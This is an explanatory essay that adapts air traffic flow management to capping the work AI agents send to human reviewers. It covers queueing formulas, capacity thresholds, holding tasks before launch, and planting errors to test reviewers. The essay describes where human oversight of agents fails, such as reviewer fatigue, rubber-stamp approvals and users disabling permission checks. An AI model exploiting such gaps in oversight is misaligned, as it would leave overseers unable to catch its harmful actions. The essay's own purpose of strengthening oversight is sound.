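# Limiting AI Agent Workloads to Human Review Capacity on the Model of Air Traffic Flow Management

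## What air traffic flow management does and how it maps onto reviewing AI agents' work

Air traffic flow management limits how many aircraft reach an airport or a block of airspace in a given period, so that the controllers there can handle them safely. Organisations face a similar problem with AI agents, which are software in which a language model plans and carries out work over many steps. Agents can now take actions and finish work faster than people can check the results. Hiring more reviewers helps up to a point. The other option is to limit the work that reaches them, as aviation has done with air traffic for more than fifty years.

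### Control and flow management

Air traffic control deals with aircraft that are currently flying. A controller, or a small team, keeps the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, a safe distance apart by telling pilots when to turn, climb or slow down. *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams* (2024) describes the usual team as an executive controller, who prevents conflicts between aircraft, and a planner controller, who coordinates with neighbouring sectors, watches for aircraft about to enter or leave, and acts as backup.

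Flow managers work further ahead and do not separate aircraft. They count the flights planned to enter each sector, compare the count with the number its controllers can handle, and delay or redirect some flights if the count is too high. In the United States this is a separate job. According to Aerospace America, national traffic managers employed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) draw up and adjust the daily flow plans. CANSO's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air navigation providers, has one phase of planning more than a week before the flight, another in the last week, and a third on the day.

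The limit protects controllers from overload. A sector can still have plenty of empty sky when its controller cannot attend to any more aircraft. Ten aircraft make 45 possible pairs to keep apart, and fifteen make 105. Most of those pairs never come close, but the controller has to work out which ones will. A controller who falls behind also cannot stop the traffic to catch up. *Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the purpose of flow measures as keeping controller workload within safe limits. International rules quoted by CANSO require flow management wherever demand at times exceeds, or is likely to exceed, the declared capacity of the control service.

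The same rules also define the service as using control capacity "to the maximum extent possible", so a flow manager who delays flights needlessly is failing too. CANSO tells managers to look for more capacity first, by adding staff or redrawing sectors, and to restrict traffic only if that is not enough. Splitting a sector gives each team fewer aircraft, but *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams* points out that it also creates more coordination between teams and leaves each less room to manoeuvre.

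According to Kraus and Hubbard, in *From Flow Control to Air Traffic Flow Management*, the FAA's predecessor agency began planning for flow control at the end of the Second World War. In 1949 its head, Delos Rentzel, argued for it with military jets in mind. Airliners of the time could circle for a long while before landing, though this was wasteful, but jets didn't have enough fuel to do the same. Rentzel proposed giving each aircraft a reserved landing time before it took off. He expected the project to take ten years, but the FAA didn't start holding New York-bound flights at their departure airports whenever the forecast delay exceeded an hour until 15 January 1969.

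Kraus and Hubbard write that the new procedure did little or nothing to reduce the total delay. It cut the time aircraft spent circling to an hour or less, which freed the airways around New York for traffic going elsewhere. Passengers still waited, but on the ground, where waiting costs little and no controller has to watch them.

### One flight and four tools

Suppose a flight plans to leave Lisbon for Vienna at 08:20 and enter a busy sector near Zurich two hours later, at 10:20. This example uses invented figures but standard flow management tools.

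The sector has a declared capacity, which is the published number of aircraft that may enter it per hour. Suppose it is 40. FAA's *Lesson 5*, a training page for flow managers, defines a sector's basic capacity as the most demand per hour that a controller can safely handle. It distinguishes this fairly static figure from an operational capacity that can change several times a day with weather and other conditions. On this morning, 52 flights are due to enter between 10:00 and 11:00, 12 more than the declared capacity.

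Ground holding delays excess flights before take-off. The flow manager caps entries at 40 an hour and gives the Lisbon flight a new take-off time of 08:45, so it reaches the sector at 10:45, when there is room. The flight spends the 25-minute delay at the gate.

Metering spaces out aircraft in flight. Controllers earlier on the route keep successive aircraft at least, say, two minutes apart as they cross the sector boundary, and the Lisbon flight slows down to fit. CANSO estimates that an aircraft can absorb only two or three minutes of delay per hour of flight by adjusting its speed. Over two hours that comes to four to six minutes, so metering can smooth out small bunches but could not have absorbed the 25-minute delay. It also adds work for the controllers who have to create the spacing.

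Rerouting sends the flight through different airspace, for instance north of the crowded sector or underneath it. This adds an aircraft to another sector, so CANSO asks managers to check, before they use any measure, whether it would only shift the congestion to a neighbouring sector.

According to Hoang and colleagues, a European order imposing such a limit has to specify a place, a time window, the flights it covers and a maximum entry rate. American programmes contain much the same items. Software then assigns take-off times, broadly in order of the flights' planned arrival times. A manager of AI agents could specify the same four items with little change.

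### Agent tasks and the two kinds of checking

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. An agent task is one piece of work that a person or another program gives to an agent, such as "find out why the nightly billing job fails and fix it". The task runs until the agent finishes or someone stops it. People can check it at two different moments.

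An approval request comes in the middle of a task. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, an approval gate, in which software classifies each action the agent proposes and pauses the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. The billing agent might ask before it deletes a table from a live database. Each request is usually small, but the task is left half done while the agent waits, and nobody can predict at the start how many requests there will be or when they will come.

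In finished-work review, a person reads what the agent produced, such as a change to the billing code, before it takes effect. This takes longer than a yes-or-no decision, and the reviewer must understand the whole piece of work. But a finished change can usually wait in a queue for a few hours, and most tasks produce just one, at a roughly predictable time.

So the aviation tools do not suit finished-work review and approval requests equally well. Delaying a task before the agent starts it, as ground holding delays a flight, works best for finished-work review, where one start leads to about one review. Approval requests are more like aircraft already in the air, and pacing them as they arrive is closer to metering. Rerouting can help with either. In practice, the type of work often determines which kind of checking dominates. *The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, 2026), an engineer's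 account of running many coding agents, separates isolated tasks that need a person only "at the final gate" from strange bugs and design questions, where most of the work is judgement from beginning to end. Osmani advises running the isolated tasks in parallel, but never the bugs and design questions.

Reviewers need protection more than controllers do in one respect, because their overload is harder to see. Too many aircraft in a sector show up on a radar screen, but an overloaded reviewer can go on approving things at full speed while the process looks healthy from outside. *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates this with two approval gates, one of which sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other five hundred. By about the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and a malicious action gets through. The paper finds that safety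 is highest when only some actions are escalated for review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a mathematical model of a team reviewing AI drafts. In the model, a rational reviewer under congestion checks fewer drafts, and checks those less thoroughly, because every minute spent on one delays all the others. This result is derived from the model rather than observed in an office, but it means that scrutiny can fall just when work piles up, even if reviewers are not lazy or careless.

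### The elements side by side

The table pairs each element of flow management with its counterpart in agent work. None of the pairs is exact, but they are good enough to reason with.

| In air traffic | In agent work | Where the pair is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sector and its controllers | Reviewer group | Controllers watch many aircraft at once; reviewers mostly take items one at a time |
| Flight | Agent task | A flight files its route in advance; an agent works out its route as it goes |
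| Entry rate (aircraft per hour) | Reviews per hour | Reviews differ more in the effort they take |
| Declared capacity | Published rate of reviews the group will accept | Aviation has established ways to set the figure |
| Departure slot | Review slot: reviewer time reserved for one task | The end time of an agent task is harder to predict than a flight's arrival |
| Ground holding | Launch hold: delaying a task before the agent starts it | A delayed flight has passengers who complain; a delayed task may have nobody |
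| Metering | Pacing approval requests while agents run | A waiting agent burns no fuel, though its work can go stale |
| Reroute | Change of reviewer, or of the kind of check | An automated check can replace a reviewer; a reroute always leads to another controller's sector |

Three of these mismatches could invalidate the comparison: the number of agent tasks has no natural limit, some tasks cannot safely be paused partway through, and nobody has measured in advance how difficult the work will be to review.

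### The vocabulary of queues

Queueing theory describes both settings with the same few quantities. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of items that come in per hour, and the service time is how long a person works on one item. Utilisation, ρ, is the share of available reviewer time that incoming work takes up. For a single reviewer, it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average service time. Bartolucci and Vivo state that a queue is stable only if ρ stays below 1. At 1 or above, work comes in at least as fast as people can clear it, and waiting times grow without bound.

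Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. If agents submit five code changes an hour, and each change takes an hour from submission to decision, five changes are waiting or under review on average. The law holds for almost any stable system, whatever order people take the items in, so a team that knows two of the three numbers can work out the third.

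Little's law does not say how long the wait will be. For that Bartolucci and Vivo use a classical formula for randomly timed arrivals. With one reviewer, the average wait before work on an item begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average service time

where c is the standard deviation of the service times divided by their average, a measure of how much reviews vary in length. Take a reviewer who needs ten minutes on average, and set c to 1, which means that reviews vary a good deal. At full stretch this person can do six reviews an hour.

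| Reviews arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average time from arrival to decision | Items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 0.92 | 2 hours | 11 |

Going from five reviews an hour to five and a half adds 10% to the work but doubles the delay. This is the reason for setting a limit somewhat below what people can manage at their best, and it applies to any queue for a person's attention.

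Errors that reviewers miss add to their workload, because the same people often have to fix them. Bartolucci and Vivo count this rework as part of the service time. If reviewers miss a mistake in one item out of twenty, and each mistake takes an hour to fix, the average time per item rises from ten minutes to thirteen. Five items an hour then require 65 minutes of work instead of 50, so the queue grows.

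### How far others have drawn the comparison

Writers on AI agents have borrowed from air traffic control several times, mostly for purposes other than limiting agents' workloads. In *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model*, Schwab (2026) compares a developer supervising several coding agents to a controller watching several radar screens. To manage fatigue, Schwab recommends working in pairs, handing over explicitly, taking real breaks, and limiting high-risk supervision to about two hours a day. These measures limit how long the person works but don't address how much work arrives. Airia's *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Need a Traffic Controller* (2026), a software vendor's post, uses the example of an airport without controllers to argue that a company's agents need coordinating with one another. Lyzr's *Agent Command Center*, also from a vendor, cites air traffic control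 as a field that outgrew what one person could track by hand. The most academic use is in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which applies its framework of human oversight to air traffic control, with controllers in charge of sectors and supervisors watching the wider flow.

Others have proposed the limit without reference to aviation. Osmani recommends matching the number of running agents to the rate at which one person can properly review their code. For most people, that number is "a low single digit". tianpan.co's *The PR Bot That Never Sleeps* (2026) gives each agent a budget of review hours. Once an agent has used up its budget, its later pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) wait for the next work period or for an exception, or the agent has to bundle them into one. This is close to a launch hold, except that the agent may already have done the work that has to wait.

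The fullest proposal is Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), which argues that limiting AI output to what people can process is the only way left to bound the expected losses from its errors. Naito followed it in August with a design in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which defines the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes to review. The design caps the review time an institution spends in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries over any submissions that don't fit. The cap keeps reviewers from overload, but Naito uses Little's law to show that if submissions keep coming faster than reviewers can clear them, the backlog and the delay grow without limit unless someone also restricts admission.

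*Flow-by-Flow* is therefore a direct and well-developed proposal to limit the load on human review, though Naito tests it only in simulations with assumed growth rates. It draws comparisons with hospitals, road signals, electricity grids and communication networks, but cites no work on air traffic flow management. It is meant for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit and the institution cannot tell outsiders to produce less, so it requires heavy submitters to give their own verified time in return for extra volume. A company that runs its own agents has more control, closer to that of a flow manager, because it can delay the start of a task. No published work appears to have adapted each of aviation's tools to that case.

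## Declaring how much review people can do in an hour

Before flow managers can hold traffic back from a sector, someone has to decide how much traffic it can take. ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026), a draft from the United Nations' aviation agency, lists what a declared capacity has to allow for: weather, staffing, equipment and anything else that affects the controller's workload. The declared figure is for normal conditions. Some providers calculate a figure each day instead of publishing a standing one.

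The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the handbook for flow managers at the European agency EUROCONTROL, calls this number the monitoring value. It is the agreed number of flights per rolling hour above which the flow managers and the local control unit consider acting together, for instance by opening another sector or capping entries. A rolling hour is any 60 consecutive minutes. If the limit of 40 applied only to clock hours, 40 aircraft could enter just before ten o'clock and 40 more just after without breaking it. The FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter* sets out the American counterpart, a trigger value that software compares with expected traffic, ideally 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead.

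An hourly count is easy to produce because it needs only each aircraft's entry time. Its main drawback, according to *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity*, is that it ignores how the traffic is distributed. Senger, a controller who works the Hannover sectors, says the control centre at Maastricht deals with this by defining a sector's capacity with four values, including an hourly rate and a limit on entries in any sliding 20-minute window. A review group has the same problem when four code changes expected over an hour all arrive at 10:00.

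The published figure is also well below the most a controller could physically do. Russo, in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, explains how European planners find it. They simulate a day of traffic through a sector, where each event, such as an aircraft's first radio call, creates tasks for the controller. They add up the minutes of work and plot them against the number of aircraft entering the sector per hour. The sector's capacity is the number of entries at which the work fills 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. The other 30% is for recuperation and for work a simulation cannot count as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. Planners class 54% to 69% as heavy load and anything above that as overload.

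Planners settled on the 70% threshold by adjusting the simulation's rules and comparing it with exercises run in real time. Another method, DORATASK, requires average workload at capacity to stay below 80%, according to the rule quoted in ICAO's *ATC Sector Capacity Assessment*. It also limits peaks, allowing workload to exceed 90% no more than 2.5% of the time. These percentages depend on which tasks each method counts, so neither method's figures apply unchanged to reviewers, though the practice of leaving part of the hour unallocated does.

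### Where reviewers start to miss things

A limit of this kind makes sense only if reviewers get worse as the work piles up. The largest direct test of this so far concerns approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares two ways of guarding the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In one, the user approves or rejects the commands the agent wants to run. In the other, called auto mode, a classifier program decides by looking for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

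Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

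The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught 6 that it had let through. Adding the human check to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only from 937 to 943, with 110 missed by both. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

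The drop from 17% to 5% is the relevant finding for setting a capacity figure, but the study's design limits what it can prove. Each tester was shown only one planted command, so the study never measured the same person twice. The drop compares testers who were shown the command early with others who were shown it late, and Anthropic does not give the size of each group or say how it chose when to show the command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The study also counted prompts seen, not prompts per hour, so it supports a limit on requests per sitting at least as much as an hourly limit.

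The setting also matters, because testers had no code of their own to lose. People working on a real project might look harder, or might relax because nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the result to explain why it was making its classifier the default. Limiting the volume can't make this check effective, because on these numbers even a fresh reviewer who saw 5 prompts instead of 50 would let through more than four dangerous commands in five.

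Figures from ordinary use suggest that people respond differently to different kinds of review requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The high approval rate is partly to be expected because most prompts concern routine, safe commands, and people may reject a plan merely because they want something else. Still, the same users evidently do push back when a question is substantial enough to think about. A single count that combines permission prompts and plans would not describe either accurately.

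For finished work, the best evidence comes from patent examination. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed some 9,000 American examiners through their careers, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. An examiner searches for earlier inventions similar to the one in the application, then either grants the patent or explains in writing why it was refused. The Patent Office sets the hours allotted for this, and each promotion reduces them by roughly 10 to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the same grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

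Supervisors assign applications within each technical group roughly at random, so a promoted examiner sees much the same mix as before but has less time for each one. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with their own earlier record. Between GS-7 and GS-14, as the time allowed fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower figure comes from estimates that also account for years of experience. Across the whole sample, examiners granted 68% of applications. Examiners with less time searched less and raised fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take the most work to prepare. The additional patents also look weaker. Inventors who won an American patent from a promoted examiner were less likely to also win one from the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

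Besides changing the hours, promotion to the top grades lets examiners sign off on decisions without a senior colleague. But grant rates also rose after lower promotions, which don't change that right, so looser supervision can't explain the whole effect.

The errors went towards leniency because an American examiner who cannot state grounds for refusal has to grant the patent, and a grant needs almost no written justification. In most code reviews and approval requests, the reviewer can likewise approve with a click but has to explain a rejection. Where refusing is easier than approving, a rushed reviewer would presumably refuse too often.

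Grant rates rose by 2 to 4 points at every step. If reviewers of agent work behave the same way, there is no clear point at which they become overloaded, so whoever declares a capacity is also choosing how many missed errors to accept.

### From minutes to a rate

Naito measures load as the number of items (V) multiplied by the time each one takes (L). Load must not exceed the reviewer time available (C), so V × L ≤ C. Both L and C refer to review at the depth the institution requires. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes per item can review at most five items in an hour. If six arrive every hour, they need 72 minutes, so either one item in six goes unread or each gets 10 minutes instead of 12.

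Naito adds that the organisation's error records can then be misleading. Suppose 100 changes contain 10 faulty ones, and reviewers catch 8 when they are careful but only 5 under pressure. Undetected errors rise from 2 to 5, but recorded errors fall from 8 to 5, so a manager who counts recorded errors would conclude that quality had improved.

Five an hour is a ceiling, and a poor figure to declare, because work doesn't arrive at even intervals or take equal time. The formula introduced earlier for the average wait, known as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, shows the cost:

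W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

As before, ρ is utilisation and c² reflects how much review times vary. If every review takes the same time, c² is 0.

A new item waits for the rest of the review in progress and then for all the items already in line. A review is in progress with probability ρ, and on average it has (1 + c²)/2 times the mean review time left to run. By Little's law, the average number of items in line is the arrival rate times the average wait, W, so reviewing them takes ρ × W on average. W therefore equals the average time left on the current review plus ρ × W, and solving for W means dividing that leftover time by 1 − ρ. With 12-minute reviews, c² = 1 and ρ = 0.80, the leftover time averages 0.80 × 12 = 9.6 minutes, and dividing by 0.20 gives an average wait of 48 minutes.

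| Reviews arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average wait, c² = 1 | Average wait, c² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 3.5 | 0.70 | 28 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 48 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 108 minutes | 270 minutes |
| 4.75 | 0.95 | 228 minutes | 570 minutes |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.95 adds three reviews every four hours and makes each item wait almost five times as long. These waits are long-run averages, so for a team at 0.95, the line would grow for days before the average wait approached 228 minutes.

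The last column shows how much uneven review times matter. Twelve reviews of 5 minutes for every one of 96 minutes are enough to produce a c² of about 4, with a mean of 12 minutes. When an item arrives during a review, that review will then have 30 minutes left on average, even though the typical review takes 5, because long reviews fill so much of the day that new items tend to arrive during one. Anyone who could identify the 96-minute reviews beforehand could plan around them. Otherwise, the declared figure has to allow for the full range of review times.

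Irregular arrivals make matters worse in the same way. Ten agents that start at nine o'clock may well finish together. Bartolucci and Vivo note that a standard approximation accounts for this by changing only the middle factor of the formula, replacing the 1 with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. This measure rises above 1 when arrivals bunch.

Items wait less when reviewers share a queue. With four reviewers, each 80% busy, and c² = 1, an item would wait about 9 minutes, compared with 48 for a single reviewer, because all four are rarely stuck at once. Sectors don't combine as well. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives an example in which a sector that takes 40 aircraft an hour is split into two that take 30 each, so twice the staff handle only 50% more aircraft. But reviewers benefit from a shared queue only if any of them can take any item. If only one person in the group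 understands the billing code, the group has a single reviewer for billing changes.

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers spend all 60 minutes of each hour reviewing, which nobody does. European planners count 42 minutes of each hour for a controller. Reviewers likewise spend time on things that aren't logged as review, such as finding out what a task was for, answering questions about the last change, or recovering after a hard one. Reid and colleagues also advise setting aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves, so that they keep the skills needed to judge the agents' work, which further reduces the time available for review.

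Nobody has measured the right allowance for reviewers, but suppose it is 30%, as for controllers. That leaves 42 minutes of each hour, which lowers the ceiling from 5 reviews an hour to 3.5 and multiplies all the waits in the table by 60/42. If the organisation will tolerate an average wait of one hour, the formula gives 2.7 reviews an hour when c² is 1, and 2.0 when c² is 4. A manager who divided 60 by 12 would have declared 5, roughly twice as many.

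All this protects only against delay, because the formula assumes that the two-hundredth review of the week is as good as the first. If tests show that people begin to miss errors at 1.5 reviews an hour, the declared capacity should be 1.5, even if the queue is short.

### When missed errors come back as work

The 12 minutes has to include rework. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the human time an AI draft takes is r + M × R, where r is the time spent checking, M is 1 if an error slips through and 0 if not, and R is the time needed to fix the error later. Checking longer lowers the chance of a miss, but each extra minute helps less than the one before, and some errors remain however long the reviewer looks.

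Their worked example compares a team that does tasks by hand with one that checks AI drafts. Tasks done by hand take an hour on average, and the times vary little, with a c² of 0.10. An AI draft takes half an hour to check, but in 15% of cases the check misses an error and the task comes back for rework. The average falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25 because most drafts take exactly 30 minutes and a few take several hours.

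Which team has the shorter queue depends on how often tasks arrive. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the waiting-time formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 for the team with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo call this divergence between faster work and longer queues the variance wedge. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Above that rate the AI team's wait is shorter, because the manual team is nearing its capacity. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI. The model therefore gives no general reason to avoid AI drafts, but it does show that average time per task is a bad basis for a capacity figure.

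The figure therefore requires a record of all the human time each item ends up taking, including repairs weeks later. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend logging this time and calculating both the mean and c² from it. Few task trackers connect a bug fix in March to the January review that missed the bug, so the total will often be an estimate.

The model also shows how far a full queue can reduce checking. Bartolucci and Vivo suppose that a reviewer glances at each draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and reads it properly only if that likelihood exceeds a threshold, θ/(κK). K is the damage done by an error that gets past review, κ is how quickly the reviewer finds errors, and θ is the harm that a minute of reviewing does to everything else in the queue. A fuller queue raises θ, which raises the threshold.

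The model is solved for two workloads that differ only in how often risky drafts turn up. Under the milder workload, the reviewer skips any draft that seems less than 11% likely to be wrong. Under the riskier one, the queue grows and that threshold rises to 33%. A draft with an even chance of containing an error gets about 46 minutes of attention under the milder workload and 13 under the riskier one. Utilisation under the riskier workload is only 62%, well short of what most managers would call overload.

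The model describes people imperfectly because they don't compute θ and may tire, or get used to clicking, in ways the equations leave out. Still, the behavior of the patent examiners and the testers changed in the direction the model predicted.

A capacity derived from records can be too high, because overloaded reviewers spend less time on each item. A manager who takes the average from a busy quarter will find, say, 7 minutes instead of 12 and conclude that the team can handle more. The higher declared capacity then brings in more work, which lowers the next average further. The only safe source for the minutes per item is a period when reviewers had enough time, or a sample that they reviewed with no queue.

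### Thresholds, signals and planted errors

Government guidance has begun to recommend setting such a figure. In guidance for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, recommend reviewer capacity thresholds. An organisation defines the maximum load a reviewer can sustain for each risk level and time period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones, or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, so these don't count towards the load.

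Declaring a separate hourly figure for each risk level also helps the queue. A single hourly count cannot cover both 30-second approvals and 12-minute code reviews, and mixing them in one line raises c². A group might declare 20 routine approvals an hour for one person on duty and 2 code reviews an hour for each of the others.

Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own numbers but name six signals to track. Most of these signals can have either a harmless or a worrying explanation.

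| Signal | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting items get older | Work is arriving faster than people clear it | One long review is holding up the line |
| Approvals per hour rise | Reviewers are spending less time on each item | The items have become simpler |
| Dwell time falls (how long a reviewer has the item open) | Reviewers are skimming | They know this part of the system better |
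| Escalations fall (items passed to someone more senior) | Reviewers no longer notice what ought to worry them | More of the work is routine |
| Overrides fall (the reviewer rejects or changes what the agent proposed) | Approval has become a reflex | The agents make fewer mistakes |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | People are missing more | The planted errors have become harder |

The first five can all look healthy even when reviewers have stopped reading. Planted errors can reveal this because somebody already knows the right answer.

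Reid and colleagues describe slipping synthetic failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of past near misses into the normal stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. For an item taken from the records, the organisation first gives people plenty of time to establish what was wrong with it, then compares their findings with what reviewers catch under everyday load. The difference is what reviewers miss because of the load, which a capacity figure is supposed to control.

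It takes months to get a usable estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose ten reviewers together handle 1,000 items a week, and one in every fifty items contains a planted error. The planted items take up 2% of the reviewing time and give 20 results a week. If the group catches 80% of them, the margin of error on one week's results is about 17 percentage points, too wide to detect anything short of a collapse. After three months it narrows to about 5 points. Each reviewer sees only about two planted errors a week, so the test can help assess the group and the load, but it is of very little use for assessing individuals.

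With enough results, the organisation can sort them by how many items the reviewer had already handled that day and how fast work was arriving. The capacity is the highest load at which reviewers still catch an acceptable share of errors. According to FAA's *Models to determine Airspace Capacity*, aviation planners must similarly check a sector's capacity figure by other means, such as observation or real-time simulation, whichever model produced it.

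The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. The commands in the Anthropic study were clearly dangerous, and a group that catches them may still miss a subtle fault in a billing calculation. Reviewers who learn to recognise the plants will score well without reviewing any better. The organisation also needs a reliable way to withdraw a planted fault after somebody approves it. The Anthropic study avoided this problem by changing only the text on the screen, which works for a command but not for a code change that colleagues may build on within the hour.

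### Who sets the figure, and when it changes

Senger asks who decides on a sector's number when safety conflicts with capacity, cost and revenue. It could be the managers who have to defend the number to governments or the controllers who have to work with it. The American system requires both to be involved. A workload model developed at national level supplies the baseline, and a centre can change it only if its flow managers and the controllers' own area agree. The FAA has the flow managers record the change and the reasons. On the day, the centre can still adjust the value for a storm or a failed navigation aid.

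In Europe, staff at the flow management position in each control centre enter changes to the monitoring value and are responsible for the result. Pierre holds them fully responsible for any overload if they leave the value out of date. For airports, international guidance quoted by ICAO suggests that a small working group set the arrival rate. The group could include controllers, supervisors, the airport authority and a major airline.

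A company could copy the American rule with few changes. Reviewers and the people who launch agents would both have to agree to a new standing figure, and someone would record the reason. Reviewers should probably be able to lower the figure for the day on their own, since they know first when a colleague is ill or the week's changes are unusually hard. Raising it can wait for evidence from errors planted to test how well reviewers catch them.

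ICAO cites a recommendation to reassess capacity every year, and earlier if delays persist or if traffic, procedures or the mix of aircraft change. Review groups would need to reassess more often, because a new version of the underlying language model can change the length of the agents' output and the kind of mistakes in it overnight, which is equivalent to a change in the mix of aircraft. According to FAA's *Capacity, Delay, Weather and Contingencies*, those who set an airport's arrival rate take the controllers' experience into account. Similarly, a team that has just lost its two senior engineers should reassess its capacity.

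Repeated breaches should prompt a review. When the same American sector triggers alerts at the same time every day, the FAA requires its managers to analyse the cause and recommend a remedy, such as redesigning the sector or spreading the traffic. If they cannot carry out the remedy locally, the problem goes to the regional office, which has 60 days to send a draft action plan to the national command centre. Without a rule like this, people come to treat a daily overload as normal. A figure can also stay in place simply because nobody revises it. When Frakes and Wasserman wrote, the Patent Office's time allotments had stayed largely the same since 1976, apart from two hours added to every application in 2010.

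Most of the pressure is to declare too high a figure. The owner of a delayed task will ask where it is, whereas a missed error may not surface for months, and nobody will trace it to the number of reviews done that afternoon. The gains from less checking are also easy to count. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests. Individuals act on the same incentive without waiting for a policy. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session that way or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

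Setting the figure too low also causes problems. Pierre tells control units to enter the number of flights they can actually accept, partly to reduce false warnings. If a review group declares 2 an hour but can comfortably do 4, people will soon bypass it. Publishing the share of planted errors the group catches, along with the length of its queue, would help prevent the figure from being set too high or too low. Anyone who wants to raise it would have to look at how the last increase affected the share of errors caught, and a group that catches nearly everything and has an empty queue would have little excuse for holding work back.

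## Holding agent tasks before they start

Once a sector or an airport has a declared capacity, flow managers can enforce it by delaying flights before take-off. This practice, called ground holding, became common in the United States during the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981. According to Bertsimas and Odoni, in *A Critical Survey of Optimization Models for Tactical and Strategic Aspects*, managers adopted it mainly to limit controllers' workload by limiting how many aircraft were in the air at once. It became permanent when they realised that it also saved fuel. An organisation that delays agent tasks to protect its reviewers would share the original aim of limiting human workload.

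### From an hourly rate to a take-off time

An ATFM regulation is a European flow manager's order that sets the place, time window, flights covered and hourly rate. The American equivalent for airports is the Ground Delay Program. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Ground Delay Program Revision* that a programme covers flights that are due to arrive during its time window, leave from an airport inside its area and have not taken off when it is issued. They note that issuing a programme earlier catches more flights on the ground but relies on a less certain forecast.

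Software then turns the rate into a list of slots. In Pierre's example, a four-hour European restriction at 28 flights an hour produces 112 slots about two minutes apart. The software provisionally assigns the slots in order of planned arrival and changes the assignments as more flight plans come in. It issues each flight's slot two hours before the flight is due to leave its gate, and after that another flight can rarely take the slot.

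The take-off time is the arrival slot minus the flying time. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes the same calculation for American programmes.

A European flight that crosses several restricted areas receives the longest of the delays that those areas would impose. Hoang and colleagues warn that this makes traffic harder to predict, because the flight reaches the other areas later than their managers had planned.

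Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* that assigning slots in order is simple but does not minimise delay. Bertsimas and Odoni report five tests on European traffic from the 1990s. An optimised schedule had about 40% less total delay than the standard method in three tests, but only about 5% less in the other two. Airlines also accept the order of the original timetable as a fair basis for assigning slots, while an optimised schedule comes with no assurance of fairness.

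### The ground-holding problem

Odoni set out the mathematical problem in 1987. The decision, as Terrab and Odoni (1993), in *Strategic Flow Management for Air Traffic Control*, define it, is whether to postpone the take-off of an aircraft bound for a crowded area, and by how much. Planners want to minimise

c₁ × (delay on the ground) + c₂ × (delay in the air)

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of delaying one aircraft for one period, and c₂ is higher because circling burns fuel. Landings in any period cannot exceed the airport's capacity, and no flight may arrive early.

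If planners know the capacity in advance, the second term disappears. Any flight that would have had to circle can wait on the ground for the same time at a lower cost. Bertsimas and Odoni write this version as

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ

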